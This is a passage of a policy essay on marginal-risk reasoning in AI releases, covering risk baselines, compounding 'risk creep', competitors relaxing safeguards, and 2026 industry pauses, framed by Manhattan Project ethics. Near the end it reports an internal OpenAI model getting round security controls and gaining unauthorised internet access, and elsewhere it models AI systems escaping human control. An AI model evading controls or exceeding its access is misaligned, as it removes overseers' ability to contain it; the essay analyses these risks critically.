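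Anscombe also thought that the atomic attacks differed from area bombing in killing a very large number of people at once, with no warning and no chance to take shelter. But her main argument would also condemn the burning of Hamburg, so she did not need to show that the atomic bomb was worse.

Truman's defenders at Oxford had already offered a version of Groves's excuse. In her pamphlet about the vote, Anscombe mocked the suggestion that merely signing an order doesn't make a man responsible for it. If Truman thought he was bombing a military base, her charge of murder applies better to the people who chose the targets. Yet he publicly claimed the decision as his own after he knew the facts, which is relevant to whether a university should honour him for it. History News Network reports that Glover thought Anscombe had voted the right way, although he did not share her absolute ban on killing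 the innocent.

### The physicist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. *Leaving Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes him explaining that he wanted the bomb only to deter the Germans and never expected anyone to use it, even against them. At a dinner in March 1944, he was shocked to hear Groves say that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up their project, and he asked to leave. Holdren's *Retrospective* calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

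His reason for taking part had a condition attached, like Walzer's defence of the early bombing. When the condition failed, he stopped. Many of his colleagues had joined for the same reason, and Rotblat, in *Rotblat Account*, lists why they stayed:

- Most often, they were curious to find out whether the theory was right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test.
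- Some accepted that the bomb might save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to oppose its use once peace had come.
- Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers.

He thought that these scientists were a minority and that most of the rest were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

The second reason is serious because it replaces the German threat with another purpose. Someone who accepted it could stay without pretending that his work made no difference. Curiosity is a much worse reason. Those who waited for the test had very little time left to object, because it took place on 16 July and the order to attack went out nine days later.

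Rotblat's departure probably did not delay the bomb. Other physicists could do his work, so his marginal contribution may have been close to zero, and a colleague who stayed could say the same of his own. He might have had more influence if others had known why he was leaving. But security officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues, according to The New York Review of Books, and he agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues had to decide whether to stay without knowing that one of them had refused to continue.

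## Marginal risk as a test for releasing AI models

Any physicist who stayed on the Manhattan Project after Rotblat left could say that the others would finish the bomb without him. Companies that build AI models often reason similarly before releasing one, asking how much it will add to what people can already do. A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to a stated baseline. Absolute risk is the total risk, including whatever existed before the model.

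It is reasonable to ask how much risk a model adds to the risk that already exists. If a chatbot will explain to a would-be poisoner how a toxin works, but he could find the same explanation with a search engine in ten minutes, withholding the chatbot would protect nobody from him. Blaming the chatbot for the whole danger would therefore be a mistake.

Absolute risk is also hard to estimate. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, explain that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence for estimating their probability. A comparison can still be informative when both probabilities are uncertain. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, describe the same difficulty in ordinary organisations. A company that wants to replace a process with an AI system often can't find out how many mistakes either one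 makes, because the results take too long to appear or cost too much to check. It may still be able to tell which of the two is worse.

The comparison is useful only if there was some risk before AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, and contrasts these with dangers that AI creates, such as a system that escapes human control. Without AI, the risk of an AI system escaping is zero, so the marginal risk is the same as the absolute risk.

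### A procedure in six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea of marginal risk into a procedure. The paper is about open models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does) anyone can download. The developer can't recall the downloaded copies, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps the weights and can watch for misuse, block users or withdraw the model. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes an earlier policy brief in which some of the same researchers urged people to measure the risk of open models relative to closed models or older technologies.

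The procedure has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add, given that risk and those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

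Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases. In the first, attackers use AI to search software for weaknesses. Attackers already had automated tools for this, and defenders could use the same tools to find and repair the weaknesses first. The researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in automating the search with open models, so they judged the marginal risk to be low. They were judging the open models of early 2024 and assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools, so their conclusion is of little use in assessing the models available now.

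The second case was sexual images of real people, made without their consent. Before open models arrived, people had long made such images with Photoshop, and users of a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 with older techniques. The researchers still judged the marginal risk to be considerable. Open models let unskilled people make images of a specific person, they can run on a phone or a laptop, and their safeguards are easy to get round. So the procedure doesn't automatically favour the developer when a harm already exists.

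Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They said that none of the six, on its own, showed that open models increased the risk, though this didn't make the studies wrong. A developer who claims that open models are safe would need separate evidence. The researchers also said that their procedure doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks and can't assess dangers that nobody has thought of.

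OpenAI made such a comparison before it released its gpt-oss models with open weights in August 2025. It trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, to find out what a determined attacker might get from it. The resulting model was less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered, and at most slightly better at biology than other companies' existing open models. This helped persuade OpenAI to release the weights.

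In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend that other developers use similar tests. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models, produced the framework together. Tse and colleagues think a developer should simulate what skilled attackers could do by modifying the weights, and compare the model with existing tools and closed models. If the model only offers capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere, they regard the added risk as minimal. They would require the most testing for an open model that outperforms the best closed ones, and much less for one that is well behind them.

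### Which world to compare with

Comparing a new model with a search engine is very different from comparing it with a rival's model. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, separate two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, for example one with only the technology of 2023. It stays fixed whatever anyone releases later. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, so it moves with each release. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes the same criticism.

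Two methods for modeling AI risk use fixed baselines. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts by estimating the risk if nobody used language models, based on past cases and how often similar events have happened. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to attacks ranging from phishing by criminals to espionage by states. Its marginal risk is the risk AI adds when every attacker in the scenario makes full use of it. This helps in judging AI as a whole, but it doesn't measure how much one developer's next release will add.

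The table shows what six leading developers compare their models with. Anthropic's entry comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and Williams and colleagues recorded the others in October 2025.

| Developer | What it compares a model with | Policy dated |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A world with only the best AI models of 2023, given as an example | July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Another developer's model, when deciding whether to adjust its safeguards | April 2025 |
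| Google DeepMind | Other publicly available models with weaker security, when deciding how well to protect its own | September 2025 |
| Meta | What could happen without the model in question | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | Tools and information currently available, including open-weight models | February 2025 |
| Amazon | Publicly available research and existing tools, such as internet search | February 2025 |

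Companies often revise these policies. Anthropic issued four new versions between April and July 2026. A developer may also use different baselines for different purposes. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI used a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, to measure how much a model would help a novice make a biological weapon.

A model meets Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would "otherwise" require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best models of 2023. If "otherwise" referred to today's world, the team might get the same help from a rival's model, and Anthropic's model would then fall short of the threshold however capable it was.

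Meta's test has this weakness because it is a but-for test. A model reaches the critical threshold only if the threatened event "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies have each released a model that could enable an attack, and nothing else could. Either model would be enough for the attack, so neither counts as critical, by the same reasoning that could clear each of the two assassins.

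### Twenty releases at 5 per cent each

Suppose that the risk from AI, measured as expected harm per year, starts at 100 units. A developer may release a model if it raises the current total by no more than 5 per cent, and every developer uses the whole allowance. After n releases, the total is

100 × 1.05ⁿ

| Releases so far | Total risk | Added by the latest release | Increase over the moving baseline | Increase over the fixed baseline |
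|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 5 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 110 | 5.3 | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 163 | 7.8 | 5% | 63% |
| 20 | 265 | 12.6 | 5% | 165% |

If each release raises the risk by 5 per cent over the level just before it, and the test allows an increase of that size, then twenty releases in a row can pass while the risk grows to 2.65 times its original level. If developers instead had to keep the risk within 5 per cent of the original level, the second release would fail.

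Risk grows faster when many developers each have an allowance. If ten of them each add 1 per cent a month, the 120 additions in a year multiply the total risk by 1.01¹²⁰, or about 3.3. Each company could say that its own releases had raised the risk by only about 13 per cent over the year.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all six companies in the table, warned about this in a June 2025 report. It used the term "risk creep" for the way small increases from many models can compound into a large one when none of them crosses a limit by itself. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk, which is the kind of growth the formula describes.

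A percentage limit also lets each release add more risk than the last. In the table, the twentieth release adds two and a half times as much risk as the first. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. But an absolute limit on each release wouldn't stop risk from accumulating. Twenty releases that each added 5 units would still double the risk.

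A developer can also stay within any limit on a single release by taking smaller steps. If a new model would add 60 per cent to the risk, the developer can release it as ten successive versions, each adding less than 5 per cent to the risk from the one before. Every version passes the test, but the public faces the same risk in the end. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a company that updates its product every month will take small steps anyway. Judging each step alone is the same narrow framing under which all hundred steps passed in the earlier example.

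These figures depend on several assumptions. If each release added only 2 per cent to the current total, twenty releases would multiply the risk by 1.49 instead of 2.65. The growth also has a limit when the risk is a probability. A 1 per cent chance of catastrophe can grow to 2.65 per cent, but a 50 per cent chance can't grow by the same factor because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent. The most important assumptions are that nothing reduces the risk between releases and that each new model adds to the danger from the old ones.

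### When the total doesn't grow

Defences may improve as companies repair their software, laboratories that make DNA to order screen their customers, and people learn to doubt a familiar voice on the phone. If defenders remove 3 per cent of the existing risk after each release, the total after twenty releases is 144 units instead of 265. If they remove 5 per cent, it is 95, slightly lower than at the start.

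The releases may have done harm despite that last figure. If the defences would have improved anyway, the risk would have fallen to 36 units without the releases. The releases then made it 2.65 times as high as it would otherwise have been, offsetting safety gains that other people had made. A developer who cites the figure to show that the releases did no harm has a better argument if the releases themselves led to the improvements, but the developer would have to support that claim.

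New models may also replace old ones. If a company switches off a closed model when its successor arrives, the total risk is not the sum of the two. But if each successor is 5 per cent riskier than the model it replaces, the twentieth successor is still 2.65 times as risky as the original. Risk stops growing only if each new model is no riskier than the one it replaces.

European transport regulation has a principle of this kind. As Williams and colleagues explain, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Railway engineers who follow this principle use a moving baseline, but they are allowed no extra risk. Each improvement becomes the standard for the next system, so the risk can fall but not rise. The 5 per cent rule causes trouble because it allows some extra risk and immediately adds each increase to the baseline.

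The transport principle assumes that the new train replaces the old one, but an open-weight model stays available after a new one is released. People who prefer the more dangerous version can keep using it after a safer one appears. An open model that is exactly as risky as the last one may therefore add some risk. How much it adds depends on the harm. A criminal who already has one suitable model may gain little from a second, but if a model gives bad medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it.

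### Limits on the total and limits on speed

The simplest remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. The Frontier Model Forum objects that this could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that companies couldn't sustain a fixed baseline without standards for the whole industry. It adds that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, a war might make an attack on a power grid more likely, and a comparison with 2023 would need to separate that change from the effect of AI.

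A deeper objection to a fixed baseline is that it doesn't show what the next release will change. Suppose twenty companies have released equally capable models, and another company wants to release one that would add nothing. Compared with 2023, its model enables a great deal, so a strict fixed limit would forbid it, though this would protect nobody. If we measure every model against 2023, we attribute the same increase to each of the twenty-one companies, which is like crediting each of Parfit's four rescuers with saving all hundred miners. The fixed baseline is still the right one for finding out whether the total risk has become too high.

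So developers need to report both. Alaga and Chen recommend that they at least make clear which baseline they use. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and an independent trust that helps oversee it must approve the risk report. This makes the argument harder to use without scrutiny, but it doesn't limit how high total risk can go.

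A budget would limit the total risk. Suppose the total starts at 100 units, each release raises it by 5 per cent, and everyone agrees on a maximum of 150. Eight releases would bring the total to 148, and a ninth would exceed the limit. Developers would gain nothing by splitting a release into smaller ones, because all of them would draw on the same budget. But somebody would have to divide the budget among the developers. If it went to whoever released first, each company would have a reason to hurry before its rivals used it up. Regulators could instead issue permits, as they do for carbon emissions, but catastrophic risk is far harder to measure than carbon. Any budget requires an estimate of total risk, and people turned to marginal risk partly because they couldn't measure the total.

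Alaga and Chen recommend, more modestly, that developers prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Those preparations have to start early, because by then some of the models may be open, and nobody can withdraw an open model. Forbidding the next release at that point would stop the combined risk from growing but wouldn't reduce it.

A speed limit would cap how much the risk may rise in a given period. It has to apply to the whole industry, because ten developers, each allowed 1 per cent a month, would together produce the 3.3-fold growth described above. If all of them share a limit of 1 per cent a month, the risk rises by about 13 per cent in a year and takes almost six years to double. A speed limit doesn't set a maximum, so someone who thinks twice today's risk would be intolerable needs a budget as well. It does give people time, which is valuable only if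 they use it to improve their defences.

### Releasing gradually so that people can adapt

Developers can argue that releasing models in small steps is itself a safety measure. OpenAI has long defended "iterative deployment", which means releasing a series of increasingly capable systems so that people can learn to deal with each before the next arrives. On this view, users and governments discover problems while the systems are still weak enough for mistakes to be survivable. If that is right, later defences are partly a result of earlier releases, and a developer can fairly count them in favour of releasing.

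Twenty releases that each raise risk by 5 per cent take it from 100 units to 265. A single release that makes the whole jump ends at the same level, and the two paths are equally risky at the end if nobody learns anything along the way. But if the eighth gradual release leads to a serious accident, developers can stop at 148. A company that develops its models in secret and then releases the strongest gives nobody that chance.

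Tse and colleagues make a version of this argument about open models. Releasing a model's weights lets defenders inspect it, adapt it and run it on their own computers, which can make a society more resilient. The overall risk falls only if these defences improve and spread faster than the models improve and reach attackers. They conclude that the same model might be safe to release in a society with strong defences but too dangerous in one without them.

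The argument therefore depends on whether defenders can adapt as fast as new models come out, and small improvements between models don't guarantee that they can. Suppose a hospital needs two years to replace its vulnerable software, and a new model appears every three months. By the time the hospital has prepared for one model, eight more have come out, each perhaps only slightly better than the last, and it hasn't had time to adapt to any of them.

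People also have to be able to see what is going wrong. A developer can study how people use its closed model, but it usually can't study how they use an open model once they have downloaded it. Learning from a mistake is also less useful if nobody can undo it. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* argues that a developer shouldn't justify releasing open weights by comparing them with its own previous open release.

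Z.AI's release of its GLM-5.3 model shows how a developer can proceed gradually without making each step irreversible. According to Tse and colleagues, the company was concerned about misuse, so it first let selected security partners test the model under controlled conditions. It then gave more people access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Until it published the weights, it could still have stopped. This staged approach fits the argument for learning and adapting better than a series of unrestricted releases does, even if those releases differ only slightly from one another.

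The argument also gives a reason to prefer small steps to large ones, but not to prefer the next small step to waiting. A developer who relies on it should be able to say what people learned from the last release and what they changed as a result. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative growth in capabilities has shifted the point at which a release is acceptable. Developers have to look back further than the previous release, or they will see only another 5 per cent increase.

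## Relaxing safeguards because a competitor has

A developer can judge its safeguards, as well as its releases, against what a rival's model already makes possible. Suppose a company stops its chatbot from helping people make biological weapons, and a competitor then releases an equally capable model that will help anyone who asks. The first company's filters cost money and sometimes block legitimate biologists, while a terrorist can now use the competitor's model. The company may conclude that removing the filters would do no harm.

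### What the companies have written

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

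A rival's model can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When an internal committee decides whether the safeguards on each dangerous model are sufficient, it considers the risk from other companies' models, among other factors. The conditions above apply to a formal adjustment, so it's unclear whether OpenAI would have to announce a decision that this risk only partly influenced.

Anthropic's policy has changed more. The original version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The table shows how the exception for reckless competitors developed.

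| Version | What Anthropic may do | What it must do in return |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop | Consult government authorities |
| October 2024, kept in May 2025 | Lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures and so poses a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to act |
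| February 2026, as revised in July 2026 | Go ahead without meeting the standards it recommends for the whole industry | Explain any reliance on marginal risk, including what it knows about competitors and what it did to encourage regulation |

In the 2024 version, Anthropic's reason for lowering its safeguards was that its own addition to the risk would be "small". The 2026 version needs no such exception, because Anthropic no longer promises to meet the full standard alone. It does make three promises that depend on its competitors:

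- If it has a model that could automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary.
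- If a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay.

The hardest case is one where Anthropic has a single close rival and that rival is careless. Anthropic then has neither a significant lead nor evidence that everyone else is safe, so neither of the first two promises requires it to delay. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the promises don't cover, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

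Google DeepMind's policy of September 2025 applies the reasoning to protection against the theft of a model's weights. The company may lower that protection if its model is no more capable than publicly available ones with weaker security. This is the most persuasive use of the comparison, because a thief gains little from stealing a model if he can download an equally capable one for free. An earlier version of the policy went further, saying that the company's adoption of its protocols could depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind dropped that sentence but kept the claim that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them.

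Meta's policy of February 2025 contains no such exception but has the same effect, because its critical threshold, for models that "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, is the but-for test from the last section. Meta also weighs the benefits of a model below that threshold when deciding how to release it. Williams and colleagues point out that other companies could then weaken their own safeguards by treating Meta's release as a new baseline, even if their models don't bring the benefits that justified it.

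### The case for flexibility

Anthropic bases its 2026 policy on a collective action problem. No single company controls the combined risk that the public faces from all developers. If one company pauses development to build better protections while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The careful company may also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

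Holden Karnofsky has given the fullest defence of the change. He helped to devise policies of this kind in 2023, later joined Anthropic, and worked on the 2026 version. He thinks it was a mistake to give the impression that the company had promised to pause alone. Some rivals are not far behind, and he expects they would see a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. Anthropic would look alarmist, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire. He also argues that a company's proposal for a slowdown is more credible if the company seems able to win without one.

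His other main argument is that a strict promise can bias a company's judgment of its own models. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might cross the next thresholds within two years, which under the old policy would probably have required protection against hackers working for governments. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that in time without stopping development, possibly for years, or restricting it almost as severely. Staff would then have a strong reason to conclude that each new model fell just short of the threshold. He thinks ambitious targets work better when people can reach them. His example is the company's defences against users who try to trick its models into helping with biological weapons, which he believes are stronger than they would have been without the policy.

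This is a good reason to avoid promises that encourage people to deceive themselves, but it doesn't show that lowering a safeguard is harmless. A company could set itself reachable targets and still refuse to weaken protections it already has. Karnofsky accepts that a lone pause could sometimes be right, but he doubts that anyone can specify the circumstances well enough in advance to promise one.

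### Adding little and making things better

Companies defend themselves with two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that their own step adds little to the risk, and the other is that the world is safer because they take part. The first resembles the Dresden navigator's plea, and the second resembles George's reason for taking the laboratory job, to keep it from a keener rival.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the second claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that the company can reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which it didn't exist. He calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and its practices attract people its competitors also want to hire. When recruits join because of one of those practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He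 reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so.

To show that removing a filter adds little harm, a company has to know what attackers can already get elsewhere. Showing that its participation helps requires evidence of how it changes what other developers do, and that evidence can count against the first claim. If competitors copy Anthropic's safeguards, they may also notice when it removes one, and the effect on them is part of what the removal adds. Competitors seem unlikely to copy improvements more readily than relaxations when the improvement costs money and the relaxation saves it.

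The second claim also doesn't justify every step the company takes after entering the industry. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's research and example reduce total risk by 3 units, while its models add 2 units with strong safeguards and 4 with weak ones. Overall, the company reduces risk by 1 unit with strong safeguards but increases it by 1 with weak ones. To defend weakening its safeguards, it would have to show that keeping them strong would lose it most of its influence. If keeping them halved that influence, to 1.5 units, the company would add 0.5 units of risk, still less than the 1 unit it would add with weak safeguards and its full influence.

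### What a company would have to verify

In an October 2025 analysis of these clauses, Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths. They note that people sometimes reason similarly in biology, where another laboratory working on a virus may add little risk if several already do. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, while AI developers would be making the comparison for themselves.

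A company that wants to lower its safeguards has to establish three things. The first is that the rival's model has the dangerous capability. Companies struggle to decide this even about their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it didn't know whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A company knows even less about a rival's model, and the rival's public statements may be incomplete or exaggerated.

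The second is that the rival's safeguards are weaker. A rival may keep some safeguards secret, and testers can't detect all of them by talking to its chatbot. Two companies may also achieve the same protection by different methods. The third is that lowering the company's own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk. Judging this requires some idea of how large an increase would be meaningful.

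A company that overestimates a rival's model or underestimates the rival's safeguards will wrongly conclude that it may relax its own, and competitive pressure makes both mistakes more tempting. The risk grows with the number of rivals. Suppose five competitors all have good safeguards, and a company has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging any one competitor's safeguards to be weak. If the mistakes are independent, the company has a 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, chance of finding at least one false excuse to relax its own.

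### Does the total really stay the same?

Suppose the company has made no mistake about its rival. Whether the total risk stays the same then depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions:

1. Attackers know about the rival's less protected model.
2. They can switch to it easily.
3. They gain nothing by using the two models together.

They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. A would-be terrorist may know only the most famous chatbot, or may lack the hardware or skill to run an open model. So if a hundred people want to make a weapon and only forty could find and use the rival's model, the company's filters may still be stopping some of the other sixty. Two models with different strengths may also help a terrorist more together than either would alone.

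Accidental harms are different because users don't seek them out. When a chatbot gives bad medical advice or encourages someone to attempt suicide, another company's equally dangerous chatbot doesn't protect that user. If a safeguard prevents one serious injury per million users, a company with 50 million users adds 50 injuries by removing it, however many its rival is already causing. The company could reply that its users would otherwise move to the rival, but it would need evidence that people prefer a chatbot with fewer safeguards, and it could count only the users who would leave.

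The risk of losing control of an AI system also grows with the number of systems. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two will escape is 1.99 per cent. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped systems might interact, perhaps by exchanging code or amplifying one another's harmful behaviour, and so do more harm together than they would separately. In these cases a developer can't excuse itself by saying that a competitor has already created the danger, because it is creating another danger of the same kind.

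### How standards fall

Even if every company assesses its rivals correctly, together they could still undermine safety standards. Williams and colleagues describe a fast way and a slow way this could happen. In the fast way, one careless developer lowers its safeguards and the others follow at once, so the least responsible company sets the standard for all. In the slow way, each company makes a change that adds only a little risk, and the additions build up as they did over the twenty releases in the last section.

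OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits how far the first process can go. If safeguards stand at 80 on some scale and one developer drops to 20, a company that follows OpenAI's rule can drop to 21 but no lower. This limit is weak because the most careless company sets it, but it would at least prevent the others from undercutting that company.

When companies misjudge one another, safeguards may keep falling even if each company intends to stay more careful than the other. Suppose two companies' safeguards both score 80. Each company underestimates the other's score by 10 points and intends to stay 5 points above it. The first company thinks the second is at 70, so it moves to 75. The second then thinks the first is at 65, so it moves to 70. The first then moves to 65, and so on. Each company believes throughout that it is the more careful one, so the fall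 can start without a careless developer. OpenAI's promise to share its evidence could stop this if the other company used that evidence to correct the mistake.

### Promises

Critics of the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy also said that employees had presented the old policy as binding, and that people had relied on it when deciding where to work and what regulation to support. This objection does not depend on how much risk the company adds. The critics argued that if a company can drop a commitment when it becomes hard to keep, it was never a commitment. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected the policy to change a great deal, and that the original idea had included exceptions for reckless competitors. He added that a voluntary pause had never been one of his main goals.

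How strong the objection is depends partly on what the company led people to believe. If Anthropic's staff told a colleague or a legislator that the company would pause, that person has a complaint even if nobody ends up less safe, just as the bandits' victims could object to having their lunch stolen however little they missed it. Karnofsky's private expectations don't remove the complaint, because other people couldn't rely on them.

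Dropping a promise can also make later promises less useful. Anthropic's commitments about competitors are meant to reassure other developers that if they invest in safety, it will too. A competitor that expects Anthropic to rewrite these commitments under pressure has less reason to go first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the company sometimes does the right thing against its near-term interests and sometimes doesn't. That record offers some reassurance, but a rival deciding whether to slow down would want to know what Anthropic will do next time.

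Williams and colleagues suggest that a developer that recognises a risk, guards against it and later weakens the protection will struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. Pointing to a competitor's behaviour may not help either, since courts have sometimes held one asbestos employer liable even though other employers' negligence would have been enough to cause the harm. Mowshowitz quotes with approval Amodei's view that AI companies should be responsible for the harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and that courts should apportion responsibility according to fault.

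### One, two and three developers

A simple model shows both why another developer may seem to add little and why this can mislead. Suppose that each developer has an 80 per cent chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, independently of the others. Each has a 10 per cent chance of aligning its system, which here means making it safe enough not to. The first such system decides what happens. If it is safe it prevents later disasters, and if not, everyone dies. With n developers, the chance of catastrophe is

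0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

| Developers | Chance that somebody builds the system | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the latest developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds less than 3 percentage points, much less than an equal share of the total of almost 30. This is an example of the saturating harm described in the first section, and the excuse that a developer adds little to the risk gets stronger the worse things already are. If each developer instead had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance for three would be 2.97 per cent, and the third would add nearly as much as the first.

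Each developer can also claim to be the third. Each adds 2.88 points to the risk when the other two are already contributing, so their marginal contributions sum to only 8.64 points, although the risk would fall by 89.28 points if all three stopped. A company that considers only its own withdrawal overlooks the option of all three stopping.

These figures assume that the developers succeed or fail independently, but the developers use similar methods and hardware, so if one can build the system the others probably can too. In the extreme case, there is an 80 per cent chance that all of them can build it and a 20 per cent chance that none can. The risk is then 72 per cent whether there is one developer or three, so an extra one adds nothing. Correlation strengthens the excuse for each company, even though the three together still produce the whole risk. It also means that evidence of danger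 from one company's model suggests the others may be dangerous too.

The model can also test the claim that a careful company makes things better by taking part. The results below assume that the third developer has a 25 per cent chance of making its system safe, that the other two still have 10 per cent, and that every developer that succeeds is equally likely to be first.

| What the third developer does | Chance of catastrophe |
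|---|---|
| Stays out | 86.4% |
| Joins and is no more careful than the others | 89.3% |
| Joins, is more careful and keeps pace | 84.3% |
| Joins, is more careful and always finishes behind any rival that succeeds | 88.8% |
| Joins and keeps pace, but relaxes its care so that its chance falls to 15% | 87.6% |
| Joins, and all three have a 25% chance | 74.4% |

A careful company reduces the risk by joining the race if it keeps pace. If its caution makes it fall behind, it would have done better to stay out. Anthropic and Karnofsky fear roughly this outcome if one company pauses alone. But a company that relaxes its care to keep up can lose the whole benefit of joining. If its chance of making its system safe falls to 15 per cent, it leaves the world at greater risk than if it had stayed out.

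In this model, a company that relaxes its safeguards to improve its chance of coming first would have to be certain of coming first whenever anybody succeeded just to bring the risk back down to 84.3 per cent. Joining can also make the others hurry. If that reduces their chance from 10 to 5 per cent of making a system safe, even the careful company that keeps pace raises the risk to 87.6 per cent.

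As the last row shows, the risk would fall by another 10 points if the other two companies became as careful as the third. Coordination therefore matters more than any choice the third company makes alone. This assumes that all three would use a slowdown to make their systems safer. If none of them did, a pause would only delay the same result.

The percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The model also leaves out harm from systems too weak to kill everyone and the chance that a government would step in after an accident. It still shows that a company may have reason to seek an agreement even if withdrawing alone would have little effect.

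### Does one company's restraint move the others?

Events in 2026 offer some evidence on whether companies respond to one another's restraint. In a September essay, Amodei called for outside evaluators with the same access as employees, for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and for coordination with China. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else. Within days, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that AI development needed to slow down. Later that month, an accord between the White House and several AI companies recommended similar steps on evaluators across the industry.

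OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control* reports that it did so after an internal model got round security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI said the pause weakened its competitive position. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI also said it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

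On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was pausing the general release of new advanced models. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a six-week delay, and assigned technical staff to safety and security in the meantime. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model in research on future ones. Amodei called the delays costly and said that no security incident had prompted them.

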